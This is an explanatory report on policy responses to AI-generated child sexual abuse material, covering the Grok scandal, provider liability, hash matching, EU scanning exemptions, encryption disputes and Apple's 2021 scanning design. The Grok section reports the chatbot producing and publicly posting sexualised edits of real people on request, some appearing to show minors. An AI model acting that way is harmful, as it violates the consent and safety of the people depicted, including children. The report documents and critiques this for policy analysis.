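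The standards require some services to detect and remove known CSAM. When the commissioner published drafts in 2023, technology companies and privacy groups objected that the requirement could force encrypted services to scan. The final versions therefore don't require a provider to build a systemic weakness into its service, develop a new way of decrypting messages, or make its encryption less effective. The provider must take other appropriate action instead.

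Australia regulated AI services, model distributors and encrypted messengers together and wrote an exception for encryption, which is evidence that regulating AI tools doesn't inevitably lead to scanning. But the exception is about encryption, and supporters of client-side scanning argue that checking a picture before it is encrypted leaves the encryption intact. A future regulator could make the same argument. Whether a scanner on the phone counts as a systemic weakness is disputed on both technical and legal grounds.

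### What happened with Grok

In January 2026, the Grok case tested how much governments could do about a large, identifiable provider. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is built into the social network X. Users could reply to a photograph of a real person and ask Grok to change what the person was wearing, and Grok would post the altered picture publicly. A few people did this in the spring of 2025. By the end of December it had become a craze, and most of the people targeted were women.

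One analysis of 24 hours on 5 and 6 January estimated that Grok was producing 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed images an hour, 84 times as many as the five largest deepfake sites combined. Many showed adults in swimwear, so the figure does not measure CSAM. In another sample of 20,000 images, about 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger, including 30 young or very young women and girls in bikinis or transparent clothes. Grok's separate website and app produced more explicit material. AI Forensics, a Paris non-profit, recovered about 800 items from them and judged that almost a tenth were photorealistic and showed very young people in sexual activity.

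Regulators moved within days. French ministers reported Grok to prosecutors on 2 January. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia and the Philippines soon followed. In the United States, California's attorney general opened an investigation and 35 state attorneys general called on xAI to stop. French investigators searched X's Paris offices on 3 February. Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026) recounts how the scandal prompted British ministers to bring into force a 2025 law against creating fake intimate images.

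The company's response was slower and less complete. On 9 January it limited the public image replies on X to paying subscribers, though other users could still edit pictures elsewhere in the service. On 14 January it announced that X users could no longer put real people into revealing clothes, but journalists found that some still could. The three Asian countries lifted their blocks between 21 January and 1 February, after the company added safeguards or promised to. In March the company also restricted image generation on the website and app to subscribers. *Wired* reported in June that people were still using Grok to make sexual deepfakes.

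This enforcement was not very impressive, but more surveillance wouldn't have helped. The pictures were on a public website, the requests passed through the company's own servers, and journalists could count both. Scanning phones would have meant searching millions of private devices for images that anyone could see on X. Regulators needed the company to change its product, and they pressed it to do so with investigations, fines and the threat of losing all its customers in some countries.

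The scale of the episode also supports the view that convenience matters. Tools for making fake nudes were easy to find long before Grok, yet a feature inside a popular app apparently produced far more sexualised pictures than the specialist sites did. This suggests that some people who wanted such images had not been willing to seek out a specialist tool.

### When is an AI provider an accomplice?

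In responding to Grok, ministers and regulators dealt mostly with the company behind it. The individuals behind a model can also be criminally liable, and *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026) examined when they would be under German law. Two public prosecutors and two legal scholars independently judged invented cases in which a user generates realistic CSAM. They initially interpreted some cases differently and resolved the differences through discussion. Their conclusions are an expert reading of the statutes, and a court might disagree.

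The user is the main offender. The person responsible for the model may be guilty of aiding the crime, but only if they acted with intent. Carelessness isn't enough, but German law does count conditional intent, in which someone recognises that a crime may result and accepts the risk. A company can't commit a crime in Germany, so liability falls on its legal representative, an independent developer, or a researcher who published the model.

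Safeguards are therefore evidence of a person's state of mind. If the provider used state-of-the-art measures against CSAM and reduced the risk to a tolerable level, a charge of aiding is unlikely. Weak or missing measures suggest that the provider accepted the risk, and advertising the model's ability to produce nudity may suggest the same. Terms of use that forbid CSAM don't protect the provider, and a prosecutor could use them to show that the provider foresaw the problem.

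A provider that hosts its model must have up-to-date safeguards each time a user makes a request, while one that offers the model for download must have them at the time of download. If someone else then modifies the model, liability moves mainly to whoever modified it last.

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues advise providers to host their models, because they can then monitor use and correct mistakes. But the law seems to give providers mixed incentives to host, since learning what users do can create duties to act. A provider who has stored a user's illegal images isn't liable while unaware of them, but must remove them without delay after finding out. Someone who releases a well-protected model as a download and hears nothing more about it faces less liability, even if the protection fails a month later. Either way, a prosecutor's evidence about the provider would come from documents, design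 decisions and the model itself. Police may need to seize a suspect's computer to prove that user's part in the crime, but this doesn't require scanning other people's devices.

### Hosts, app stores and payment firms

Most nudification services are small businesses that depend on other companies to host their sites, show their advertisements and process card payments. Each of these companies can refuse to serve them, whether or not a law requires it.

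Advertising may matter most for services that depend on new customers. Alexios Mantzarlis, a researcher at Cornell Tech, found in January 2025 that one such service had run more than 8,000 advertisements on Meta's platforms in two weeks, and that about 90% of its traffic came from Facebook and Instagram. Meta sued the company behind it that June. Search engines can also make the resulting images harder to find. Google said in 2024 that changes to its rankings had cut exposure to explicit images by over 70% in searches for fakes of particular people. Google's figure covers the images, not the tools used to make them.

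App stores have screened apps less carefully than their published rules suggest. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, found 47 apps in Apple's store and 55 in Google's that could digitally undress people. Apple said it then removed 28. That same month, campaigners and three US senators asked both companies to drop Grok and X from their stores.

Lawsuits and regulators have taken some services offline. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudification sites that had received 200 million visits in six months. By the following summer, ten had closed or become unavailable in California. In Australia, the eSafety Commissioner sent a formal warning to a British company whose services were getting about 100,000 Australian visits a month and had featured in cases at schools. The company withdrew from the country in November 2025.

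Payment firms have shown that this sort of pressure works quickly, but also that users can get around it. In May 2025 a large site for sharing image models banned models that imitate real people, under pressure from its card processors. Two months later the news site 404 Media reported that users had copied more than 5,000 of the banned models to another host. Most of these imitated adult celebrities, but users could copy other kinds of banned models in the same way.

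All these figures measure availability or traffic, not how many fake images people stopped making. A blocked visitor may give up, find another site or use a general-purpose chatbot, and nobody has published a good estimate of how many do each. Casual users are probably the most likely to give up, as they are when an AI service refuses a request.

Financial pressure also harms lawful businesses. A card company doesn't have to prove that a site has broken the law before cutting it off, and it has little reason to distinguish carefully between abuse and legal adult material. This harm is real, but it is different from searching the phones of people who have never visited the site.

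### Private users

Companies that sell AI tools have to be visible to customers, so the authorities can usually find them too, though some may be in countries that won't cooperate. Private users are harder to find because they don't need to attract customers. The AI Act excludes personal use, Britain's nudification offence is aimed at makers and suppliers, and the Take It Down Act's criminal offence applies only when someone publishes material or threatens to. Britain's ban on possessing a CSAM generator will cover private users when it takes effect, but police will still need a reason to search a person's computer.

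Police will often have a lead, because people buy models, boast on forums, and upload pictures or send them to victims. Irish police had 244 investigations open into images made with Grok by March 2026, about half of them concerning child abuse material. Britain's Act also makes it an offence to run or moderate an online service with the intention of facilitating child sexual abuse. The offence carries a maximum sentence of ten years and was not yet in force in the August text. Prosecuting the people who run a forum may lead police to its members.

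Someone who downloaded a model long ago, uses it alone and shares nothing may never give police such a reason. Supporters of scanning are right that laws on AI tools miss this person, but scanning messages would miss them too, because they share nothing. Only a system that inspected the files on everyone's computers would have a chance of finding them.

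## What can online services detect when they can read what users share?

When a company can read what users share on its service, it has a chance to find abuse images without scanning anyone's phone. In 2025, online companies sent NCMEC 61.8 million images, videos and other files, most of them connected with suspected CSAM.

### From upload to report

PhotoDNA is the best-known system for recognising images that have already been catalogued. Microsoft and Hany Farid, then a professor at Dartmouth College, began developing it in 2009. The original version turns a picture black and white, divides it into squares and measures the shading of each one. Those measurements form the picture's fingerprint. Resizing a picture or slightly changing its colours leaves the pattern of light and dark mostly intact, so the fingerprint barely changes. PhotoDNA doesn't recognise faces or identify what a picture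 shows.

The service checks whether the new fingerprint is within a set distance of any on its list. A simplified example with 16-bit fingerprints shows why that distance is hard to choose. Suppose a listed abuse image has the fingerprint 1011 0010 1110 0101, and the distance between two fingerprints is the number of positions at which they differ.

| Uploaded picture | Fingerprint | Distance | Threshold of 1 | Threshold of 3 | Threshold of 5 |
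|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resized copy of the listed image | 1011 0110 1110 0100 | 2 | Missed | Found | Found |
| Cropped copy of the listed image | 1001 0011 0110 1111 | 5 | Missed | Missed | Found |
| Unrelated beach photograph | 0011 1010 1100 0001 | 4 | Ignored | Ignored | Wrongly flagged |

No threshold finds both copies and spares the beach photograph.

Chance matches also become more likely as the list grows. There are 65,536 possible 16-bit fingerprints, and 697 of them lie within three bits of the listed one, so an unrelated picture with a random fingerprint has about a 1% chance of matching it. With 100 such fingerprints on the list, the chance of matching at least one is about 66%. Real systems use much longer fingerprints, which make accidental matches far rarer. But NCMEC's shared list has millions of entries, and the fingerprints of real pictures aren't random. Two portraits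 against a white wall, for example, may have similar shading.

A careful company has a person check the match. If the reviewer confirms it, the company removes the picture, usually closes the account and reports the user. American companies report to NCMEC, which tries to work out where the offence took place and passes the case to the police there. In 2025, 77% of the reports concerned uploads by users outside the United States.

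Police can do little with a report if they can't tell where the offence happened. More than 10% of the companies' reports in 2025 lacked enough information for NCMEC to determine this. NCMEC named twelve companies that left out this information in more than half their reports, including Amazon's AI division, the chatbot company Character Technologies and xAI. It says Amazon and xAI improved in early 2026.

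Police can also skip the review. The BKA, Germany's federal criminal police, accused a hosting company of distributing child pornography because of two legal YouTube videos, one of them a 1988 documentary about the composer Hans Zimmer. According to *BKA meldet Kinderpornografie, die keine ist* (Meister, 2026), the police had evidently not checked the videos and admitted the mistake only after journalists asked about it. Watching the videos would have revealed the error, whatever its cause.

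### What changes when the image is new

Hash matching misses newly generated images, as IWF's *EU Failure on Child Safety* points out. But once a user reports a new image, a classifier flags it or an analyst finds it, reviewers can confirm that it is illegal and add its hash to the list used for matching. Services can then block copies of it, just as they do with photographs.

The usefulness of a list therefore depends on how often people share the same image. Suppose an image is shared k times, and the first m copies go out before its hash reaches the list. Hash matching can then find at most

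(k − m) / k

of the copies. If people share an image 100 times and the hash arrives after the fifth, a perfect system could find 95% of the copies. If they share it only five times, it finds none.

Photographs of real abuse can circulate for a long time. Images of one child have appeared more than 1.4 million times in files sent to NCMEC over 20 years. Someone with an image generator can make new pictures and has less need for old ones, which would reduce k. But people who collect abuse images also trade AI-generated ones, and any picture that becomes popular will eventually reach a list. NCMEC's figures don't show how often AI-generated images recirculate, so the size of the problem is uncertain.

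It is also unclear how much of today's detection depends on lists, because NCMEC's annual figures don't separate files found by hash matching from files found by classifiers. Companies reported 55.7 million images and videos in 2025, of which 21.2 million were unique, so about 62% were further copies of something else in the reports. That percentage is a rough guide to what hash matching could contribute, rather than a measure of its actual share. A classifier or a user may have found some of the repeats, and some of the unique files may have been on a list for years.

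According to ECPAT, an international network of groups against the sexual exploitation of children, platforms that use detection technology submitted 99% of reported images and videos. That figure can include images the platforms learned of from users, and "detection technology" covers both methods.

The two methods also make different mistakes. In 2022 the *New York Times* reported that Google had closed the accounts of two fathers after its classifier flagged pictures they had taken of their young children for medical reasons. Matching against a hash list would almost certainly not have flagged the pictures. A service that wants to find newly generated images has to accept some risk of such mistakes, and the size of that risk depends on the classifier's error rate.

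Lists of known CSAM can help prevent AI misuse even when the output would be a new image, because many users start with an existing one. According to NCMEC's breakdown, around 96% of the 2025 reports about users possessing, making or trying to make AI-generated CSAM involved a file the user had uploaded, with or without a text request. If the uploaded file is on a list, the AI service can stop the user before the new image is made.

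That percentage probably overstates how often offenders work this way. Companies check uploads with well-established tools, so they are more likely to notice an illegal upload than an illegal request written in evasive language. The figures also leave out people who run a model on their own computers, unless they later share the result where a company can see it.

### Is there a child to rescue?

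NCMEC's analysts labelled more than 14.6 million files in 2025, noting details such as the child's apparent age and any violence. Once they have labelled a picture, hash matching identifies later copies automatically, so they can concentrate on unfamiliar material that might show a child in danger now.

New AI-generated images all belong to that unfamiliar category. An analyst who mistakes a synthetic child for a real one may send police looking for somebody who doesn't exist. Mistaking a real child for a synthetic one is worse, because a child who is being abused may get no help.

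So far, AI-generated files seem to cause problems more by creating doubt about which images are real than by their volume. All the files that NCMEC staff categorised as AI-generated from 2023 to 2025 equal only about 1% of the number of files labelled in 2025 alone. Staff may have mistaken others for photographs. But once realistic fakes are common, analysts have to consider whether each unfamiliar picture is AI-generated, even though the great majority are real.

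A child may need help even when a picture is known to be synthetic. NCMEC knows of more than 275 direct victims of AI-generated CSAM identified in 2024 and 2025, and in many of those cases the offender was someone in the child's life with direct access to them. A fake nude of a neighbour's daughter, for example, may be the first sign that she is in danger.

Some AI companies mark the pictures their models produce, which could help services sort AI-generated pictures from others. A provenance label is a signed record, attached to a file, of which tool made or edited it. A watermark is a faint pattern in the picture itself that software can read. Labels are often lost through ordinary file sharing. Watermarks tend to last longer, though editing can damage them.

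An analyst who finds a reliable mark learns that AI was involved and perhaps which company to ask for account records, which could help an investigation. But a marked picture may still be an altered photograph of a real child, and an offender might try to pass off a photograph of real abuse as synthetic. A missing mark means very little, because someone running an open-weight model can leave it out. Marks can therefore help analysts decide what to look at first, but letting software discard marked files unseen would be reckless.

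These watermarks are also a poor way to find CSAM, because nearly all AI pictures are lawful and a watermark only indicates how a picture was made. A service would still need a hash list or a classifier to identify pictures that show abuse.

### Two gaps in the EU's legal cover

EU privacy law generally forbids companies to monitor private messages without users' consent. Companies have twice gone months without a temporary exemption that lets them look for CSAM voluntarily. These gaps are the closest thing to an experiment on what scanning achieves.

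During the first gap, reports to NCMEC of CSAM from accounts in the EU fell by 58% in 18 weeks. IWF dates the fall to late 2020, while ECPAT puts it in 2021. Both are probably describing the same fall, since, according to Thorn's *A new child safety gap in Europe and why it matters everywhere*, the gap opened at the end of 2020 and lasted about seven months.

The most likely explanation for the 58% fall in reports is that one or more large companies stopped scanning. Five companies submitted more than 75% of reports in 2025, so a single company's decision can change the total dramatically. The fall is good evidence that voluntary scanning generates a large share of reports. It isn't evidence that abuse rose or fell, and IWF warns that fewer reports don't mean less abuse. It also doesn't measure how many children police failed to identify as a result.

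The second gap began on 3 April 2026, after EU lawmakers failed to agree on an extension, and ended on 31 July. The renewed exemption doesn't cover encrypted messaging services, as CP24's *EU renews online child sex abuse detection powers* (2026) notes. Thorn had warned that this gap might last two to three times as long as the first, and the BKA had predicted a "drastic" fall in reports.

The German figures showed no such fall by late June. The BKA was still receiving more than 500 reports a day from NCMEC, according to *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* (Meister, 2026). The average in 2024 was about 562 a day. The BKA said the numbers had dropped slightly, that they regularly fluctuate a good deal, and that it could not yet establish a concrete link with the end of the exemption.

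Its president, Holger Münch, sounded more worried. In osna.fm's *Niedersachsen Pushes for European Framework to Combat Online Child Abuse*, he describes a noticeable decrease in NCMEC reports since the exemption ended, but gives no numbers. A slight fall could be noticeable, so the two statements don't strictly contradict each other, but they leave very different impressions. IWF says the 2026 lapse exposed the consequences of political delay, but the only fall it cites is the 58% from the earlier gap.

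The two gaps probably differ mainly because most of the scanning continued in 2026 after its legal cover lapsed. The Star's *EU warns urgent to patch legal gap on online child sex abuse* (2026) reported that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Snapchat had announced they would carry on. Meister says they relied on other legal grounds, such as the EU's Digital Services Act and their own terms of service. We therefore can't tell from the 2026 figures what would happen if companies stopped scanning.

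Meister's conclusion that the exemption is unnecessary goes too far. Four large companies were willing to scan for four months on a disputed legal footing, while lawmakers were trying to restore the exemption. Smaller companies may be more cautious, and even large ones might stop if a court ruled against them.

### What a report is worth

The number of reports is not a reliable measure of how many children a system protects, because many reports may not be criminally relevant. Germany's federal police (BKA) received 205,728 reports from NCMEC in 2024, but only 106,353 of them, about 52%, were criminally relevant under German law, according to a joint press release from the BKA, the interior ministry and the child abuse commissioner (BMI, BKA and UBSKM, 2025).

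Meister calls the rest false reports, though they may not all be software mistakes, because a picture can break a company's rules or American law and still be legal in Germany. Even so, the BKA received almost 100,000 reports in a year about people who hadn't committed a crime under German law. Donata Vogtschmidt, a member of the German parliament for the Left party, objects that such reports intrude on the intimate privacy of minors in particular.

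More reports wouldn't necessarily lead to more arrests. The BKA's staff already have more reports than they can comfortably handle. Münch says in heise online's *Sexual abuse* that 75% of leads currently result in a suspect being identified, and he expects 95% if internet providers have to keep records of their customers' IP addresses for three months. His estimate suggests that German police are losing some cases for lack of connection records, though keeping those records would be another kind of surveillance, affecting every customer.

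It is harder to find out what happens after a suspect is identified. In *Effiziente Strafverfolgung im digitalen Raum* (Rupp, Jünger and colleagues, 2026), members of the far-right AfD party asked the German government in September 2026 how many of the 106,353 relevant reports from 2024 had led to investigations, searches, charges or convictions. German police recorded 42,854 offences involving child abuse images in 2024, but comparing the two totals doesn't give a success rate, because one suspect may be the subject of many reports and some cases begin with an ordinary tip or an earlier arrest.

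The American totals are also a poor measure of protection, because they depend heavily on what companies must report. Reports of child sex trafficking rose by 323% in 2025, and NCMEC attributes much of the increase to a 2024 law that required companies to report it. Amazon's reports about its training data also increased the total, though they gave police no usable information about offenders or victims.

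In 2025, NCMEC staff escalated more than 53,000 reports, about one in 400, as urgent or as involving a child in imminent danger. ECPAT says that detection leads to the identification of thousands of victims each year, but its figure doesn't show how many of them police would have found anyway.

Critics are right that report counts mostly measure how hard companies look and how much the law makes them disclose. But besides leading to arrests and rescues, detection can get abuse material taken down. When NCMEC asked companies to remove images and videos in 2025, removal took 2.6 days on average. Removing a copy has some value for someone whose childhood abuse images are still circulating, even if the police never find who uploaded it.

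## What did earlier disputes over encryption establish?

Companies can check only the material they can read, which excludes anything protected by end-to-end encryption. Long before anyone proposed scanning phones, governments tried to keep a way into encrypted communication, in a series of disputes known as the "crypto wars". Both sides still use many of the same arguments about scanning, but police then wanted decryption keys rather than scanning.

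### The Clipper chip

In the early 1990s American law classed encryption as a munition. Companies could sell it freely at home but needed a State Department licence to export it, and they wouldn't get one for a product the government couldn't break. In April 1993 the government offered to let them export strong encryption if they used the Clipper chip, which gave the police a way to decrypt it.

Clipper relied on key escrow, in which a third party keeps a copy of a key that can unlock messages. As Matt Blaze explains in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011), a call between two Clipper devices worked like this:

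1. The devices agreed on a key for that call.
2. The sending chip transmitted a 128-bit block along with the encrypted speech. The block held the chip's serial number (32 bits), the call's key, itself encrypted with a second key unique to the chip (80 bits), and a checksum (16 bits).
3. The receiving chip decrypted nothing until it had a block with a valid checksum.
4. Police tapping the line could read the serial number and take it to two agencies, each holding one share of that chip's unique key. With both shares they could recover the call's key and listen.

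Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T, found a flaw in the third step in 1994. The receiving chip didn't have the other chip's unique key, so it couldn't check whether the block contained the right key for the call. It could only test the 16-bit checksum, which has 65,536 possible values, so someone trying random blocks would find an acceptable one after about that many attempts on average. The call would then go through with full-strength encryption, and the police would recover a worthless key.

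NIST (1994), the US government's standards agency, replied that Clipper still met its basic objective of secure communication with lawful wiretaps. This reply was partly fair. The flaw let users hide from the police without letting strangers listen in, so it isn't evidence that criminals will steal police keys.

The Clipper chip is better evidence about the problem of making a device enforce a rule against its own user, which scanning shares. Clipper was tamper-resistant hardware with a secret design, and users could still defeat the rule through the chip's normal interface. A scanner in a messaging app would be software on the user's own phone.

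Blaze thinks key escrow would have failed even without the flaw. It required special hardware just as software was making encryption almost free, and the database of keys would have been an attractive target. AT&T was the only company that made a full product with it, and each unit cost more than $1,000. By the end of the decade the government had given up and relaxed the export rules.

Encryption didn't thwart wiretaps on the scale police had predicted. In 1992 an FBI unit warned that within three years at most 40% of wiretaps would be intelligible. Blaze reports that in 2010 American investigators encountered encryption in six of 3,194 wiretaps, and still got the evidence in all six. The 2010 figures are a poor guide to the present because they predate the spread of encrypted messaging apps. They also leave out cases in which police didn't attempt a wiretap because they expected it to fail.

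### "Going dark"

Phones and apps later began to encrypt data by default, and the FBI renewed its campaign. Its director, James Comey, gave a speech called *Going Dark* (2014), a phrase for police losing access to evidence they have legal authority to collect. He said he wanted a "front door", with court orders and clear rules, rather than a back door. A few months later the British prime minister, David Cameron, said the country must not allow a means of communication that the state couldn't read even with a warrant.

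Fifteen computer scientists and security experts, including Blaze, responded. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2015), in *Keys under doormats*, argue that such access would make everyone less secure. The main argument has four steps:

1. If police are to read encrypted messages, somebody must hold a key, or be able to write software, that opens them.
2. A key works for whoever has it, with or without a warrant.
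3. Police want quick access to any user's messages, so the key has to cover a great many people and stay within easy reach. This makes it well worth stealing.
4. Once a company can open messages for one government, other governments can order it to do the same, and any of them can misuse the access.

Escrow would also undo a protection called forward secrecy. Many services now create a new key for each session and delete it afterwards, so a thief who breaks in for a week can read that week's messages but not last year's. If every session key is sent with the message, encrypted with a long-lasting police key, whoever steals the police key can open every old message that has been recorded.

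There is evidence for the third step. For ten months in 2004 and 2005, unknown people used the lawful-interception interface in a Vodafone telephone switch to tap the phones of about 100 senior members of the Greek government, including the prime minister. Chinese agents broke into Google's database of surveillance targets, presumably to learn which of their spies the Americans had noticed. When the US National Security Agency examined telephone switches built for government wiretapping, it found security problems in every one submitted.

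These cases prove that outsiders can take over systems meant for the police, but they don't show how often it happens. Abelson and colleagues describe the number of known cases as small. Telephone networks have had built-in interception for decades, and people still use them. Apple holds the keys to most of the data in an ordinary iCloud account. The argument against stored keys is therefore that each one adds a risk for everybody, which grows with the number of people the key covers, not that every one ends in disaster.

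Governments reply that the law has always allowed searches of private places. In November 2026 a British government spokesperson said that a judge can authorise access to a criminal's home, parcel or car, and that the online world is no different (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*).

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks no warrant should give access to private messages, but it doesn't answer the security argument. Police can search one house without requiring every builder to leave them a spare key. Escrow, however, alters the encryption of every user, including people no judge has ever considered. A warrant requirement limits what honest officers do with the keys, but a thief who obtained them could ignore it.

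### One locked iPhone

In February 2016 the two sides disagreed over a much narrower kind of access. After a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California, the FBI had a dead attacker's locked iPhone. A judge ordered Apple to write a version of the phone's software that would remove the limits on guessing the passcode. Abelson and colleagues note that iPhone hardware allowed one guess every 80 milliseconds. At that speed, someone could try all 10,000 four-digit codes in about 13 minutes.

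Apple refused. Its open letter, *A Message to Our Customers* (2016), said the order threatened its customers' security and had implications far beyond the case. But Princeton CITP's *Apple, the FBI, and the San Bernadino iPhone* (2016) pointed out that Apple could have tied the software to that phone's serial number, so it wouldn't work on any other.

Locking the software to one phone's serial number deals with most of the danger of theft, so Apple's warning about a general back door was partly overstated. The lock does much less to protect Apple from further court orders. Once Apple had written the software, it would have found it hard to tell another court, at home or abroad, that the job was impossible.

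No court settled the question, because the FBI got into the phone with outside help and dropped the case. That outcome fits Blaze's earlier observation that investigators can usually find readable data on some device, even when they can't break the encryption. But two senior technical officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, objected in 2018 that this kind of hacking conflicts with the demand that governments disclose the security flaws they find, according to The Record's *Apple launches new legal challenge against UK over iCloud access*.

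### From keys to pictures

Decryption keys and hacked phones help police investigate people they already suspect, but they don't help a company detect abuse images sent by a customer nobody suspects. End-to-end encryption already prevented WhatsApp from checking messages for such images on its servers, and in December 2023 Meta began making it the default for personal chats in Messenger as well.

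Child-safety groups and police therefore wanted something that escrow was not designed to provide. Lawfare's *The Law and Policy of Client-Side Scanning* describes the change as a move from "going dark" to "going around" encryption. Client-side scanning gets around encryption without requiring a key to the message.

An escrowed key can open everything a suspect writes, and police are supposed to use it only with a warrant. A scanner looks for only one kind of picture, but it searches every user's phone, whether or not the user is suspected of anything. Since a scanner needn't contain a key that opens messages, the argument about stolen keys doesn't apply directly. The worry about compulsion still applies, because a government could order a company to search for something else.

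The dispute became heated in Britain after a BBC newsreader received abuse images over WhatsApp. Dan Sexton, the IWF's chief technology officer, said there were "tried, trusted, and effective methods" for stopping such images and that WhatsApp had in effect switched them off. Meta said current methods were incompatible with end-to-end encryption. Greenberg's *Encryption Targeted Over Spread of Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* includes both statements and notes that WhatsApp and Signal had threatened to leave Britain over a proposal to scan messages before encryption.

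### Does scanning "break" encryption?

Supporters of client-side scanning are right, in a narrow sense, that it leaves encryption intact. The cipher and keys don't change, and an intercepted message is just as hard to read.

People choose an encrypted app because the company promises that only they and the recipient can read what they send. Whether scanning breaks that promise depends on what happens after a message is scanned.

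| Arrangement | Who else can learn about the content | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| Key escrow | Police with a warrant, or anyone who steals the keys | Everything |
| Company holds the keys | The company, police with a warrant, or a thief | Everything |
| Scan that blocks and reports | The company or the police | That a file matched, and often the file itself |
| Scan that only blocks | Nobody, if the software works as described | Nothing |

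When a scan reports its results, every file it flags loses the privacy that encryption promised. If the scanner wrongly flags a lawful family photograph, a stranger may see a picture that the sender believed was private. The company learns only that the other files didn't match, which reveals very little about them when nearly all files are lawful.

A scan that only blocks a picture is harder to object to on these grounds, because no third party learns that anyone tried to send it. IWF's upload prevention can work this way, and saying it "breaks encryption" is misleading. Critics still have reasonable complaints. Users have to trust that the software does no more than the company says, and an update could add reporting later. Security researchers also warn that scanning software gives attackers something new to exploit, as Ramokapane, Huan and colleagues (2026) note in *Children Are Not the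 Enemy*.

### Britain's order to Apple

Encrypted backups raise the same problem as encrypted messages. Apple's optional Advanced Data Protection setting keeps the keys to most iCloud data on the customer's devices, so Apple can't read the customer's photos or backups, even with a warrant. The Record points out that any search for illegal images in such an account would have to happen on the device, as Apple planned in 2021 before abandoning the idea.

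In January 2025 the British government took a different approach and gave Apple a technical capability notice, a secret order under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. According to Keenan and Basri (2026), in *The Ticker Tape*, such a notice requires a company to maintain the ability to help when it receives a warrant, which can include removing encryption the company has applied. The notice doesn't itself authorise surveillance. The company needs permission to reveal that the notice exists.

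The Washington Post revealed it anyway, and in February Apple withdrew the setting from Britain. Apple said that British customers would no longer be able to choose end-to-end encryption for ten kinds of data, including photos, notes and device backups. Fifteen other kinds, such as health data and stored passwords, remained end-to-end encrypted by default, as did iMessage and FaceTime. Apple repeated that it had never built a back door, which was true, and that it never would.

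Keenan and Basri say that the order required access to protected data worldwide, the sort of compulsion that *Keys under doormats* had warned about. The US government objected, and in August 2025 its director of national intelligence announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. In October the *Financial Times* reported that Britain had issued a new order in September. The new order apparently covers only British users.

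The tribunal that hears complaints about surveillance dismissed Apple's first challenge because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026. The government still argued that even confirming that the notice existed would damage national security. On 19 November the tribunal's judges, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026), rejected that argument and confirmed that Apple had received a notice. They haven't published its contents or decided whether it is lawful, and a full hearing is likely in the first half of 2027.

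New users in Britain still couldn't turn on the setting as of 21 November, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026). Existing users would eventually have to turn it off to keep their iCloud accounts, but Apple had not set a deadline.

The notice affects where a search could take place. Apple can check photos on its own servers when it holds the keys, so the British approach removes one reason for scanning phones. But the notice doesn't order Apple to look for abuse images, and a power that depends on warrants won't find offenders whom nobody suspects. The approach also leaves British customers unable to protect their backups from a thief who gets into Apple's systems, and the great majority of them will never be the subject of a warrant.

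## How did Apple's photo-scanning plan work, and why was it dropped?

On 5 August 2021, more than three years before Britain's order, Apple announced a system to find abuse images in iCloud without looking at the rest of its customers' photos. It planned to start with American users but dropped the system sixteen months later without launching it. Few companies have published such a detailed design for client-side scanning.

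New America's *A Technical Explainer on Apple's Concerning Privacy Changes* (2021) points out that the plan was easy to confuse with two other features Apple presented alongside it. One gave advice to people who asked Siri about child abuse or searched for it. The other warned children about nudity in Messages. If a child received or tried to send a sexually explicit picture, a classifier on the phone would trigger a warning, and the child could choose whether to continue. Parents could opt to be notified if a child under 13 continued. The feature did not use a list of known images and never sent reports to Apple or the police. Apple released it in December 2021 and has since expanded it.

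The iCloud plan covered adults as well as children. It looked only for known CSAM, and it could end with a report to NCMEC.

### From a photo to a report

Apple couldn't legally hold abuse images, so child-safety organisations would supply the fingerprints. Apple would keep a fingerprint only if at least two organisations under different governments had submitted it, which would make it harder for one government to get a political picture onto the list. Apple would then encrypt the list and include the same list for every user in the iPhone's operating system.

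The phone would check only photos on their way to iCloud. If a user turned off iCloud Photos, it would check nothing.

For each photo, the phone would first compute a fingerprint with NeuralHash, Apple's perceptual hash. NeuralHash takes a set of measurements from the picture and reduces each one to a single bit, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *How Apple intends checking images for CSAM* (2021). Cropping a photo slightly or turning it black and white should leave all the bits the same. This mattered because Apple's system needed identical fingerprints for a match, while PhotoDNA accepts close ones.

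The phone would then compare the fingerprint with the encrypted list without learning whether it matched. Otherwise a user could have found out which images were on the list. Apple relied on private set intersection, a technique for finding what two lists have in common without revealing the rest. Decentralized Thoughts' *The Private Set Intersection (PSI) Protocol of the Apple CSAM Detection System* (2021) describes Apple's version as a new variant. The basic idea works with small numbers and a list of one image, if both sides keep only the remainder after dividing by 23:

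1. The listed image has the fingerprint 5. Apple raises it to a secret power, 3, and puts the result on the phone: 5³ = 125, which leaves 10.
2. The phone picks a random number, 4, and raises the list entry to that power: 10⁴ = 10,000, which leaves 18. It uses 18 as the key to encrypt some details of the photo.
3. The phone also raises the photo's own fingerprint to the power of 4 and sends Apple the result. If the photo is the listed image, that is 5⁴ = 625, which leaves 4.
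4. Apple raises this number to its secret power: 4³ = 64, which leaves 18. Apple now has the key.

If the photo's fingerprint is 7 instead, the phone sends 9, Apple calculates 16, and the details stay encrypted. The phone can't tell the two cases apart because it doesn't have Apple's secret power. Apple can't work back from 9 to 7 because it doesn't have the phone's random number. Real systems use enormous numbers because anyone could guess ones this small. Apple's protocol was also more elaborate than this example.

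Apple called the encrypted details a safety voucher. Each voucher held a photo's fingerprint and a small version of the picture, and the phone would upload one with every photo. As Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) explains, each voucher had two layers of encryption. Apple would be able to open the outer layer if the photo matched, and the inner layer only if the same account also had enough matches.

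Apple enforced this second condition with threshold secret sharing, which splits a secret into pieces that are useless until someone has enough of them. The simplest version uses a straight line on a graph. Suppose the secret is 7, the height at which the line y = 7 + 3x crosses the vertical axis. Each share is a point on the line. The share (1, 10) reveals nothing by itself, because lines through that point can cross the axis at any height. A second share, (2, 13), determines the line, and therefore the secret. For a threshold of 30, the line is replaced by a curve that takes 30 points to determine.

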